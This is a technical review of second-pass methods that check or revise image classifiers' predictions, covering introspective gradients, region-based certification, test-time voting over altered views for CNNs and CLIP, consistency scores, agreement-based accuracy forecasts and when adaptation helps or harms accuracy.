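Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Introspective Learning*, compare the network's first choice with every other class, not only with the leading candidates. For a picture that the network labels "cello", they frame each comparison as a question, such as "Why cello, rather than violin?" Each answer is a *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how the loss would respond to small changes in the network's weights if the other class were the right label. A small second network then classifies the image from these gradients.

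The last layer of a classifier multiplies the image's features $h$ by a list of weights $w_j$ for each class, which gives that class's logit. With the standard loss (cross-entropy), if $I$ is the class in question, the gradient for the weights of class $j$ is

$$\nabla_{w_j} J = (p_j - t_j)\,h$$

where $t_j$ is 1 if $j = I$ and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the features are two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and the weights are (1.5, 1.0) for cello, (1.2, 1.2) for violin and (0.8, 0.5) for banjo. The logits are then 4.0, 3.6 and 2.1, as in the cartoon violin example, and softmax over these three classes gives the probabilities below.

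| Class | Logit | Probability | Gradients if "violin" were the right label | Gradient when the class itself is the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cello | 4.0 | 0.55 | (1.10, 0.55) | (−0.90, −0.45) |
| violin | 3.6 | 0.37 | (−1.26, −0.63) | (−1.26, −0.63) |
| banjo | 2.1 | 0.08 | (0.16, 0.08) | (−1.84, −0.92) |

Training moves weights against the gradient, so to make "violin" the answer, it would raise violin's weights, lower cello's and barely change banjo's. The method keeps only the last column, one gradient per class, and joins the six numbers into one list for the second network. Banjo has the largest values because the network would have to change most to make it the answer.

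Prabhushankar and AlRegib use an approximation to compute all the gradients in one step instead of one step per class. Accuracy was about the same with the approximation (71.6%) as without it (71.4%). They also got better results with a squared-error loss than with cross-entropy. With squared error, each gradient is proportional to $(z_j - M)\,h$, where $M$ is the average highest logit on the training images.

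In both formulas, every gradient is the same list $h$ multiplied by a single number that also depends only on $h$. The gradients therefore contain no information about the image that the last layer didn't already have. They re-express this information as products of features and scores, and the second network learns from labelled training images how to use these products.

### What the gradients improve

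The new form seems to help on damaged images. Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested it on an extended version of CIFAR-10-C with 19 types of damage, after training the second network only on undamaged photographs.

| First network | CIFAR-10-C, first choice | CIFAR-10-C, from gradients | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.89% | 71.40% | +3.51 |
| ResNet-18, after removing noise from the test images | 65.02% | 68.86% | +3.84 |
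| ResNet-18, trained on adversarial images | 68.02% | 70.86% | +2.84 |
| ResNet-18, trained on six kinds of damage | 76.86% | 77.98% | +1.12 |
| A wider network trained with AugMix | 89.85% | 89.89% | +0.04 |

AugMix is a training method that mixes several altered versions of each training image. The gradients barely improved the accuracy of a network trained this way, so they seem to fix weaknesses that better training also removes. They still improved its calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy, reducing the average gap between the two by 43%. For the ordinary ResNet-18, the gap fell from 0.14 to 0.07.

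The gains were larger for more severe damage and for blur, and smaller for changes in brightness, contrast and saturation. The gradients barely changed accuracy on undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs, where ResNet-18 scored 91.02% before and 90.93% after. This method is unusual among those here because its second pass helps on unfamiliar images while barely changing accuracy on familiar ones, though many correct predictions could still have become wrong without showing in the net figures.

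A bigger second network doesn't by itself explain the improvement. A single layer using the 640 gradient values reached 71.0% on CIFAR-10-C. Retraining the original last layer on its usual 64 features gave 67.9%, and replacing it with three layers lowered accuracy to between 63.6% and 64.8%.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib's explanation for the robustness is less convincing. They argue that noise can change the first choice by disturbing one comparison between classes, but has to disturb many to cause an error in the second network. But all the comparisons use the same features, so noise that distorts the features distorts every comparison. If a cartoon violin produces nearly the same features as a photographed cello, its gradients will also look like those of a cello. Prabhushankar and AlRegib also warn that the second stage can strengthen any bias in the first, and recommend human intervention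 between the stages for sensitive uses.

The method is also hard to apply when there are many classes, because the list of gradients grows with their number. The list has 640 numbers per image for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and would have about two million for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes.

### Looking again at the predicted object

A system can also use its first prediction to decide where to look. *Having Second Thoughts?* (Lee and Vijayan, 2024; first released in 2023) describes Second Thought Certification, which uses the predicted label as a search term. If the classifier's answer is "cello", two other models search the image for a cello and mark the region where they find one. The system crops that region, enlarges it to the classifier's normal input size and classifies it again. It certifies the original answer if the new answer is the same. If the search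 finds several regions, one match is enough. If it finds none, the system searches for the superclass instead.

This second look can add information because the search models were trained on much more data than the classifier, and the crop can remove a misleading background. Suppose the classifier calls a violin an airship because of the blue sky behind it. A search for an airship will probably find either nothing or the violin, which the classifier may no longer call an airship once the sky is cropped out. The system rejects "airship" if the search finds nothing or the classifier changes its answer.

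Confusion between similar objects is harder to catch. If the classifier calls a violin a cello, the search for a cello will probably find the violin, and the same classifier may well call it a cello again. Consistent with this, Lee and Vijayan found that certification removed more of the mistakes between broad categories than of those within one. It also let through some answers that named a real object in the image but not the labelled one, such as "paddle" for a picture of a canoe.

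Lee and Vijayan first blanked out everything except the predicted object. Across six networks and five subsets of ImageNet, the networks' answers before and after blanking matched for 64% to 80% of the images. The system lost roughly 10 points of accuracy or more because it rejected many right answers. Keeping some background around the object reduced that loss, especially for canoes, perhaps because their plain shape is hard to recognise without water around it.

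On ImageNet-A, the photographs that had fooled earlier classifiers, the choice of second classifier made a large difference:

| Classifier for the second look | Share of images flagged |
|---|---|
| Same as the first, five of the six networks | 49% |
| Same as the first, VGG-19 | 22% |
| Different from the first, average of 30 pairs | 66% |

An image is flagged if the second answer differs from the first or the search finds no region. A second network makes partly different mistakes, so it is less likely to repeat the first one's error. But a high share of flagged images doesn't show that the check works, because a second classifier that answered at random would flag nearly everything. A more useful measure is how many wrong answers the check flags for each right answer it flags.

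### Withholding an answer is not correcting it

Second Thought Certification can reject "cello", but it has no rule for choosing "violin" instead. Suppose a classifier labels 70 of 100 images correctly, and the check certifies 60 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The certified answers are 86% accurate, 16 points above the classifier's overall accuracy, but the check hasn't corrected any errors. If rejected answers count as wrong, accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, and if the system falls back on the first choice, it stays at 70%. The check is still useful if a person can examine the 30 rejected images, 20 of which are mislabeled.

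Lee and Vijayan's *Two out of Three (ToT)* (2025) adds a third prediction so the system can sometimes replace an answer. The first prediction comes from the whole image and the second from the marked region, both blurred and unblurred. This version searches for the superclass, such as "dog", because the search model finds broad categories more reliably than breeds.

The third prediction comes from the layer just before the classifier's output. The method divides this layer's feature maps into a grid of nine cells and matches each cell to one of 1,000 typical patterns from the training images. A table records how often each pattern appeared with each label. Softmax turns these counts into probabilities, which the method averages over the nine cells. Because softmax exaggerates differences between counts, each cell assigns nearly all its probability to one label. For example, if a pattern appeared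 12 times with violins and 10 times with cellos, softmax over those two counts gives violin a probability of 88%.

The system then decides as follows:

- If the prediction for the blurred region matches the original one, the original answer stands.
- Otherwise, the system takes the top label from the third prediction and accepts it if it matches the original answer or one for the region.
- If it matches neither, the system tries the second label from the third prediction in the same way.
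- If that fails too, the system gives no answer.

Suppose the original answer is "cello" and the answer for the region is "violin". If the third prediction ranks "violin" first, the system changes its answer to "violin". If it ranks "banjo" first and "cello" second, the system keeps "cello". If it ranks "banjo" first and "bow" second, the system gives no answer.

Lee and Vijayan tested this on two subsets of ImageNet, with 78 and 64 classes, on which the original classifiers were 86% to 95% accurate. With an unblurred region, the first comparison rejected about 6% of ordinary images, and the remaining answers were more accurate than before. Blurring the region raised the accuracy of the accepted answers and the number of rejections.

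Most of the tests used adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to fool a particular classifier. With enough blur, the first comparison flagged more than 80% of them. When the system then gave a final answer, it was right about 60% to 90% of the time, depending on the classifier. These right answers were corrections, because the attacks had been built to make the original answers wrong. The percentages exclude images for which the system gave no answer.

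Success against adversarial images is weak evidence that the method will work on other kinds of shift. Blurring can remove a tiny, carefully designed change, but it can't turn a sketch into a photograph. The three predictions also come from one classifier, and the third uses features that feed directly into the first, so two predictions may match only because they share a mistake.

Lee and Vijayan found that taking more than two labels from the third prediction left fewer images unanswered but made the answers less accurate.

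## Does agreement across altered copies of an image identify the right label?

A classifier can label cropped, mirrored or blurred copies of an image as easily as the original, so the simplest way to look for agreement is to take a vote among its predictions for those copies. How much the vote helps depends on how often the classifier labels each copy correctly and how often it mislabels several copies at once.

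### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose there are two possible labels and five views of an image, and the network labels each view correctly 60% of the time. If its errors on the views are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are right is

$$10 \times 0.6^3 \times 0.4^2 + 5 \times 0.6^4 \times 0.4 + 0.6^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

The majority is therefore right about 68% of the time. If each vote is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time, so voting makes a bad classifier worse. With 25 votes, the two figures become 85% and 15%. If all the views always get the same label, voting leaves the accuracy at 60% or 40%.

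Real views fall somewhere in between, because a figure like 60% is an average over easy and hard images. Suppose each view is right 80% of the time on two-thirds of the images and 20% of the time on the rest, and the errors are otherwise independent:

| | Easy images | Hard images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| One view | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Majority of five views | 94.2% | 5.8% | 64.7% |
| Majority of very many views | 100% | 0% | 66.7% |

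Five votes now add 4.7 points instead of 8.3, and accuracy cannot exceed 66.7% however many votes are used. On the hard images, voting removes most of the right answers a single view would get by luck.

The same network classifies every altered copy, so its biases affect all the predictions. If it mistakes a cartoon violin for a cello because of how the cartoonist drew the body, it will probably make the same mistake on the mirrored cartoon. Random crops also overlap, so the same misleading detail can appear in many of them.

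With more than two labels, the right one can win without a majority, as long as it gets more votes than any other. Suppose the right label is violin and it gets 40% of the votes. It wins if cello, banjo and bow get 20% each, but loses if cello gets the whole 60%. When a network confuses look-alikes, the wrong votes tend to go to a single label, and these mistakes are common among the errors a second pass could fix.

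### Voting while the network changes

One way to make votes less alike is to alter the network between them. *Leveraging Test Time Consensus Prediction for Robustness Against Unseen Noise* does this by extending Test-Time Training, the method that adjusts a network by having it recognise how far an image has been rotated. The network has a shared body and two outputs, one for the class and one for the rotation. Test-Time Consensus Prediction repeats four steps for each image:

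1. Rotate the image by a randomly chosen angle.
2. Record the network's class prediction and its guess at the rotation.
3. Count the class prediction as a vote only if the rotation guess is right.
4. Adjust the shared body to make its rotation guesses better.

The class with the most votes after $M$ rounds is the answer:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_j \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\hat{R}_i = R_i]\;\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = j]$$

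where $R_i$ is the true rotation in round $i$, $\hat{R}_i$ is the network's guess and $\hat{y}_i$ is its class prediction. Each $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Step 3 uses the picture's orientation, which is known without any labelling. If a network can't determine which way up a noisy picture is, it has probably not recognised the object in it. But getting the orientation right doesn't show that the network has identified the object, since it can detect that an instrument is upside down without being able to distinguish a violin from a cello.

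The table gives accuracy under noise, averaged over the paper's separate results for each kind of noise. The first two rows cover four kinds at all five severities, and the last covers three kinds at the highest severity.

| Test set | Ordinary network | Test-Time Training | Consensus prediction | Extended version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 65.0% | 68.6% | 71.7% | 78.9% |
| TinyImageNet-C (200 classes) | 39.0% | 41.9% | 44.5% | 50.5% |
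| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 1.5% | 3.7% | 4.4% | 5.0% |

On the two smaller sets, consensus prediction beats Test-Time Training by about 3 points. That difference includes the effect of the rotation check as well as the vote. On the worst ImageNet-C noise, where the ordinary network is nearly always wrong, the extra gain is only 0.7 points. On undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 92.1% with Test-Time Training and 93.1% with consensus prediction.

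The extended version first removes noise by rebuilding each image from a learned stock of visual patterns. It also trains the network on rebuilt images with guidance from a larger network. With no updates or votes at test time, these changes gave 73.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, so they improved accuracy more than voting did. Adding Test-Time Training raised accuracy to 76.6%, and using consensus prediction instead raised it to 78.9%.

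### Voting among confident crops

Methods for CLIP usually vote over random crops, many of which miss the object. They therefore need a way to discard bad crops, and most use *entropy*, a measure of how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the labels:

$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

*Test-Time Prompt Tuning for Zero-Shot Generalization in Vision-Language Models* (Shu, Nie and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard method. It makes many crops and mirrored copies of an image, keeps the views whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and averages their probabilities. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels have equal shares. The method then adjusts the text that CLIP combines with each class name to make that average more certain, and uses the new text to classify the image.

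In *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2024), Farina, Franchi and colleagues found that the adjustment rarely changes which label ranks first in the average, so they dropped it. Their method, ZERO, takes the original image and 63 altered copies, keeps the 30% of these views whose predictions have the lowest entropy, and gives each of them one vote. The next most confident views break any tie.

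The name refers to the softmax temperature. Dividing the logits by a number close to zero pushes all the probability onto the top label, so averaging across views becomes a vote. This matters when the model is confident but wrong about one view. Suppose two views of a violin give violin 55% and cello 45%, while a third gives cello 95% and violin 5%. The average favours cello, 62% to 38%, but violin wins the vote two to one.

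Cropping makes CLIP overconfident. On ImageNet and four of its variants, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 1.9% to 8.3% for the original images and from 9.6% to 22.2% for the most confident crops. Accuracy on those crops was about the same as on the originals or better, so Farina and colleagues keep the predicted label of each crop that passes the confidence filter and then ignore its confidence.

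The results below are for CLIP with ViT-B/16. The last column combines ZERO with an average over seven phrasings of each class name.

| Test set | CLIP | Prompt tuning | ZERO | Seven phrasings, no vote | ZERO with seven phrasings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7% | 69.0% | 69.3% | 68.3% | 71.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1% | 47.9% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 50.6% |
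| ImageNet-R | 74.0% | 77.1% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 47.9% | 54.8% | 59.6% | 49.9% | 62.8% |

ZERO beats prompt tuning on every set and takes about a tenth of the time, 0.06 seconds per image instead of 0.57. The gains from voting and better phrasing also add up, whereas those from the label tree and better phrasing mostly overlapped.

The gain over plain CLIP is 2 to 3 points on most sets but almost 12 on ImageNet-A. Agreement may not be the main reason, because some of the votes are based on detail that was missing from the first pass. A crop enlarges part of the photograph, so a small object takes up more of the network's input and keeps detail that shrinking the whole picture removes.

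### Where the vote fails

Farina and colleagues justify ZERO with Condorcet's jury theorem, which uses the same arithmetic as the five-vote example. The theorem requires independent votes, and they acknowledge that overlapping crops are not independent. It also requires each vote to be accurate enough, and their results show the effect of votes that are not.

On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, CLIP was right on 42.0% of the original images but only 35.2% of the crops it was confident about. ZERO lowered accuracy to 34.3%. In one example, CLIP labelled the three most confident crops of a forest "highway or road", each with about 75% confidence. These crops look nearly the same, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond what any one of them provides.

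Nine other specialised datasets show a similar pattern. The less accuracy CLIP lost on confident crops compared with whole images, the more ZERO improved on CLIP (rank correlation −0.95). With ZERO, accuracy rose by 2.1 points on cars, where a close-up may show a logo or brand name, and fell by 1.5 points on cats and dogs. These figures come from a stricter filter that keeps only 10% of the views.

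The later *Fair Context Learning for Evidence-Balanced Test-Time Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses votes only to select a set of candidate labels. The votes come from the most confident views, and a separate stage chooses among the candidates, so it can still choose the right label when a similar-looking class has the most votes.

### Does confidence pick the right views?

In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) changed one stage of the crop-based method at a time and measured accuracy on ImageNet-A. The choice of views accounted for 18.9 points, the way of combining them for 2.1, and the adjustment to the text for −0.03, so most of the benefit of these methods comes from choosing views well.

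They then looked at errors that a better choice of views could have fixed, where the averaged prediction was wrong but at least one of the 64 views had the right label. These made up 49% to 73% of all errors. To test whether entropy could find the right views, they used *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if three right predictions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.5, the right prediction scores higher in five of the six pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

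Entropy ranked right views above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.79 over all images for ViT-B/16, but only 0.50, which is chance level, on the fixable errors. The drop could have been a statistical artefact, because selecting images with a wrong average also selects images whose confident views are wrong. Sukumar and Thayasiyam therefore used a random half of each image's views to decide whether its error was fixable, measured the AUROC only on the other half, and got the same result.

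On those errors, keeping the most confident views gave the right label 20.2% of the time, compared with 17.2% for views kept at random. Using the true label to choose the same number of views gave 84.0%. That is a generous upper bound, since one of 64 crops can get the right label by luck, but selecting by confidence achieved less than a twentieth of the same gain over random selection. Selecting by confidence can discard crops that show only background, but it can't identify which views are right when the network confidently labels most of them "cello" and a few "violin".

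Later scoring rules have improved on entropy only slightly. Sukumar and Thayasiyam compared three rules on the same views from 15 datasets: standard entropy, a variant called Tsallis entropy, and a combination of entropy and crop size.

| Rule for choosing views | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Mean of 15 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 61.5% | 46.4% | 77.3% | 59.6% | 63.2% |
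| Tsallis entropy | 61.6% | 47.0% | 77.8% | 60.8% | 63.6% |
| Entropy and crop size | 62.0% | 47.8% | 78.7% | 59.9% | 64.2% |

Preferring larger crops helped on 14 of the 15 datasets. However, its two settings were tuned on other images from the same dataset, while the entropy rule had no tuning. The comparison used 2,000 images per dataset and the paper's own version of the shared recipe, so it doesn't show how ZERO itself ranks against newer methods.

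### Agreement as a warning

Altered copies can also help to judge an answer without voting on a new one. Kalita and Singh do this with their Decision Consistency Framework, which makes six mild changes to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. It then computes three scores:

$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}^{(k)} = \hat{y}], \qquad D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \left|c - c^{(k)}\right|, \qquad C = \frac{S + (1 - D)}{2}$$

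Here $\hat{y}$ and $c$ are the label and confidence for the original image, $\hat{y}^{(k)}$ and $c^{(k)}$ are those for copy $k$, and $K$ is the number of copies. $S$ is label stability, $D$ is the average change in confidence, and $C$ is the overall consistency score. If five of six copies keep the label "cello" and confidence changes by 0.06 on average, then $S = 0.83$, $D = 0.06$, and $C = 0.89$.

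$D$ can miss a change of label. If the top prediction switches from cello at 52% to violin at 52% on an altered copy, $D$ counts no change in confidence. Kalita and Singh tried three other definitions, but the consistency score was still worse than plain confidence with each of them.

The earlier bound on label flips has a short proof. Call the gap between the top two logits the *margin*. For another label to overtake the first choice, the fall in the first choice's logit plus the rise in the other's must at least equal the margin. If the two changes have sizes $a$ and $b$, then $a + b \le \sqrt{2}\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, and the square root of $a^2 + b^2$ can't exceed the total distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ that the logits move. A flip therefore requires

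$$\text{margin} \le a + b \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

An alteration reaches this limit when it moves the two logits by equal amounts in opposite directions. In the cartoon violin example, lowering the cello logit by 0.2 and raising the violin logit by 0.2 closes the 0.4 margin and moves the logit vector a distance of 0.28.

The first pass already gives the margin, so consistency can add information only if right and wrong predictions with similar logits move by different amounts. Kalita and Singh tested this on undamaged images by grouping predictions with similar margins. Within those groups, the amount of movement separated right predictions from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515.

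Label stability was least useful for detecting confident mistakes. Among predictions with at least 90% confidence, its AUROC was 0.51, compared with 0.77 for the margin.

The same bound gives a guarantee that takes little computation. Kalita and Singh measured how far the logits moved on a set of unlabelled images, then certified any new image whose margin was large enough that nearly all of those movements would leave its label unchanged. With the allowed failure rate set at 5%, the rule certified 23% of images, and only about 0.02% of all images were certified but flipped anyway. Certified answers were right 98.9% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the rest. However, a threshold set on clean CIFAR-10 images certified fewer than 1% of damaged ones. The guarantee covers only flips under the six alterations, so a certified label can still be wrong.

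### When the warning adds information

Kalita and Singh's main tests under shift used 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks and the full CIFAR-10-C dataset, which has 19 types of damage at five severities. Overall, the consistency score separated right from wrong predictions slightly less well than plain confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.828 against 0.835. The gap was a little wider on undamaged photographs, at 0.904 against 0.920.

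The results behind this average vary widely by type of damage. Consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 under the four kinds of noise, but it was worse by about 0.04 under blur and about equal or worse under weather effects and digital damage.

Noise also made the networks most overconfident, with average confidence 38 percentage points above accuracy. Across the 19 types of damage, adding the consistency scores to confidence helped more when the networks were more overconfident (rank correlation 0.88).

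This may be because a light blur removes some of the noise, so if the label changes afterwards, the noise probably caused the original label. On noisy images, a score based on the blurred copy alone had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for the margin. The first pass can't show whether noise caused a label, because two images can have the same inflated logits even if noise caused the label of only one. Blurring an already blurred image doesn't remove the original blur, which may be why the method gains nothing on blurred images.

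Consistency is hard to use in practice because the benefit depends on the training data. Kalita and Singh trained a small model to combine consistency with confidence. Training it on labelled examples of the same noise improved the AUROC under noise by 0.13. The improvement was 0.07 with training on damage that included other kinds of noise, 0.01 with clean images only, and almost nothing with unrelated kinds of damage. For blur, training on other kinds of damage made the ranking worse.

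Confidence is also misleading on adversarial images, because the attack makes the network confident in the wrong label. For the smallest attack tested, the consistency score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence, which is worse than guessing. An attacker who knows about the check can make the altered copies agree as well. Under a somewhat larger attack of this kind, the consistency score's AUROC fell to 0.09, though only 6% of those attacks still changed the label.

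Averaging confidence across copies worked better than measuring their disagreement. On undamaged photographs, the mean confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies had an AUROC of 0.939, higher than both ordinary confidence and the consistency score. Averaging can cancel some of the error in the original estimate, whereas counting how often the predicted label changes mostly gives a noisier version of the margin. The framework also made the networks 8 to 15 times slower because it needs seven passes per image.

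### Stable and wrong

A set of retinal scans called OCTMNIST shows how stable wrong answers can be. A ResNet-18 network with only its last layer trained on the scans was right on 62.9% of the test images, yet on average 91% of the altered copies kept the original label. (The 2-degree rotation left these tiny images unchanged. Without it the figure would be about 90%.)

Mismatched features were an obvious possible cause, because the rest of the network had been trained on ImageNet photographs. To test this, Kalita and Singh compared accuracy with the average consistency score, which was 0.30 higher. Retraining the whole network on scans reduced the gap to 0.16, and a network never trained on ImageNet still had a gap of 0.21, so mismatched features can't be the whole explanation.

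Class frequencies partly explain why wrong answers can be stable across copies. The four classes are equally common in the test set, but in the training set 47.2% of the scans were normal and only 8.0% showed drusen, small deposits under the retina. The ResNet-18 network recognised just 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong answers for them were as stable as any others. It had learned a bias towards the common classes, which affects every copy of an image in the same way.

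Correcting for the frequencies works as in the earlier violin and cello example, written here as a constant added to each class's logit:

$$z_y' = z_y + \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{test}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{train}}(y)}$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the share of images in class $y$. Drusen gains $\ln(0.25/0.08) = 1.14$ and "normal" loses 0.64, so drusen moves up by 1.78 relative to "normal" on every scan. Averaged over all the convolutional networks tested on the scans, the correction raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53% and closed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy. It used the true test frequencies, which a real user may not know. Frequencies estimated from unlabelled scans closed only about 15% of the gap. The remaining gap has no clear explanation.

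The researchers then produced the same failure on purpose by removing 98% of the birds and cats from CIFAR-10's training images and testing on equal numbers of every class. The network recognised only 9% of the birds and cats, but it gave 82% of the altered copies of those pictures the same label it had given the originals.

### A warning does not name a replacement

A consistency score can indicate that an answer may be wrong, but it doesn't provide a replacement. In the retinal experiment, the frequency correction changed answers, while the consistency score had rated many of the wrong answers as reliable.

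Correcting an error also takes more disagreement among the copies than detecting one. Suppose the first choice is "cello" and two of the six copies get "violin" instead. Label stability falls to 0.67, low enough to cast doubt on the answer, but a vote still returns "cello" by four to two. To change the label, most of the copies would have to flip, and mild alterations rarely do that. On CIFAR-10, adjusting the contrast changed the label for 2.5% of images, and JPEG compression, the most disruptive of the six alterations, changed it for 21.7%. Stronger alterations would flip more labels, but they made the consistency score worse at finding errors.

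Even with two possible labels, switching to the other one after a warning is justified only if more than half of the flagged answers are wrong. With 1,000 labels, rejecting "cello" leaves 999 others. Ge and colleagues therefore use changes in the predicted label across phrasings and a mirrored copy only to flag doubtful images, and they correct the labels using new label text. Lee and Vijayan's check on a marked region also needed a third prediction before it could replace an answer.

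### Agreement between models forecasts accuracy

Agreement is more informative about a whole test set than about a single image. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) measured how often each pair among hundreds of networks gave the same label on ordinary images and on shifted ones. On many datasets, the pairs fell along a straight line when the two agreement rates were plotted against each other. The individual networks' accuracies, plotted the same way, fell along nearly the same line.

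The line appears after a *probit* transformation, $\Phi^{-1}$, which converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0 and a share of 95% becomes 1.645. The relation is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{shifted}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{ordinary}}) + b$$

and the values of $a$ and $b$ from the agreement line serve as estimates for the accuracy line. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so this gives a forecast of accuracy on new data from unlabelled images and one labelled set of ordinary ones.

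On CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, for example, the agreement line has $a = 0.870$ and $b = -0.239$. For a network that is 95% accurate on ordinary photographs, the forecast is $0.870 \times 1.645 - 0.239 = 1.19$, which corresponds to an accuracy of 88.3%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 87.4%.

Baek and colleagues' best version also uses each network's agreement with the others. The table compares its average error with that of a simpler method, which uses the agreement between models directly as the accuracy estimate. The second column shows how closely the agreement figures follow a straight line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

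| Shifted data | Fit of the agreement line | Error using the line | Error using agreement directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 2.1 points | 6.7 points |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 1.00 | 1.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Satellite images from other years and regions | 1.00 | 1.3 points | 9.0 points |
| Tissue scans from another hospital | 0.23 | 5.5 points | 6.8 points |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.42 | 5.0 points | 7.4 points |

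The forecasts are good where the line fits, but it fits badly in the last two rows and the forecasts there are poor. A user can check the fit in advance because the check, like the forecasts, needs no labels. The networks can also be versions of a single network saved at different points in its training. These gave forecasts within 2.2 points on a repeat of the CIFAR-10 test set and 3.6 points on ImageNet-V2. It is unclear why agreement and accuracy share a line, and other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, don't show the same match.

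If the forecast accuracy for 10,000 foggy photographs is 88%, about 1,200 answers are probably wrong, but the forecast doesn't show which ones. Two networks that both call a violin a cello count as agreeing. If one says "cello" and the other says "violin", their disagreement lowers the forecast but doesn't show which answer is right.

Later tests suggest that such forecasts are less dependable on natural shifts. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten forecasting methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. One method used agreement between models, and another measured how often altered copies of an image keep the same label. Most methods worked well on artificially damaged images but generally failed on real changes in style, background or camera.

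## When should the second pass overrule the first choice?

An estimate of first-choice accuracy can help decide whether to use a second pass at all, because changing answers is riskier when most of them are right. The same rule can therefore reduce accuracy on familiar images and improve it under distribution shift.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a gate flags some images for a second pass. Let $e$ be the share of flagged images whose first choice is wrong, $r$ the share of those that the second pass rescues, and $b$ the share of right first choices that it breaks. Accuracy rises only if

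$$e\,r > (1-e)\,b$$

In this formula $r$ is a share of all the wrong flagged images, including those whose right label is outside the candidate set.

If $e$ is 0.2, then $r$ must exceed $4b$. If $e$ is 0.6, it only has to exceed about $0.67b$. Take a rule that rescues 30% of wrong answers and breaks 10% of right ones, and apply it to 1,000 flagged images:

| | Familiar images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
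| Wrong at first | 200 | 600 |
| Rescues | 60 | 180 |
| Breaks | 80 | 40 |
| Change in accuracy | −2 points | +14 points |

In practice, $r$ and $b$ change too. Shift pushes more correct labels out of the candidate set and can make the new evidence less reliable. But with $e$ at 0.6 and $b$ at 10%, the rescue rate could fall from 30% to about 7% before the rule began to reduce accuracy.

A gate helps mainly by raising $e$. CLIP with bare class names is wrong on 36% of ordinary ImageNet images, so a second pass on every image needs a rescue rate at least 1.8 times its break rate. CLIP was wrong on 78% of the images that Ge and colleagues' gate flagged, which lowers the required ratio to 0.28.

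This analysis assumes that a rescue and a break matter equally, which may not be true. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021), which calls breaks "negative flips", describes research on people who make decisions with the help of an AI system. New mistakes on cases the system used to get right can damage trust and joint performance even when average accuracy rises. If a break does twice as much harm as a rescue does good, the required ratio doubles, from 0.67 to 1.33 in the shifted example.

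### When adaptation helps, harms or does nothing

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, measured how the benefit of changing predictions depends on the damage to the images. They tested one CIFAR-10 network on all 75 combinations of damage type and severity in CIFAR-10-C, with 10,000 images for each. They compared three methods, none of which compares candidate labels:

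- BN-adapt recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its internal features, taking them from each batch of 200 test images.
- TENT does the same and then adjusts the rescaling to make the network's predictions more certain.
- EATA makes TENT's adjustments using only images with fairly certain predictions that differ from earlier ones.

The table shows TENT's results, averaged over the fifteen types of damage. The last column applies the break-even condition to the original network's accuracy.

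| Severity | Original network | TENT | Gain | Rescue rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90% | 90.87% | +3.97 | 6.6 × break rate |
| 2 | 81.34% | 89.12% | +7.78 | 4.4 × break rate |
| 3 | 74.92% | 87.55% | +12.63 | 3.0 × break rate |
| 4 | 67.64% | 84.79% | +17.15 | 2.1 × break rate |
| 5 | 56.49% | 81.42% | +24.93 | 1.3 × break rate |

TENT raised accuracy by an average of 28 points under noise and 15 under blur, but only 8 under digital damage and 5 under weather effects. In the hardest case, the most severe impulse noise, it raised accuracy from 27% to 67%. Huang and colleagues likewise note that adjusting a network's normalisation works best when a shift changes local image statistics, and helps less when the shift is more abstract.

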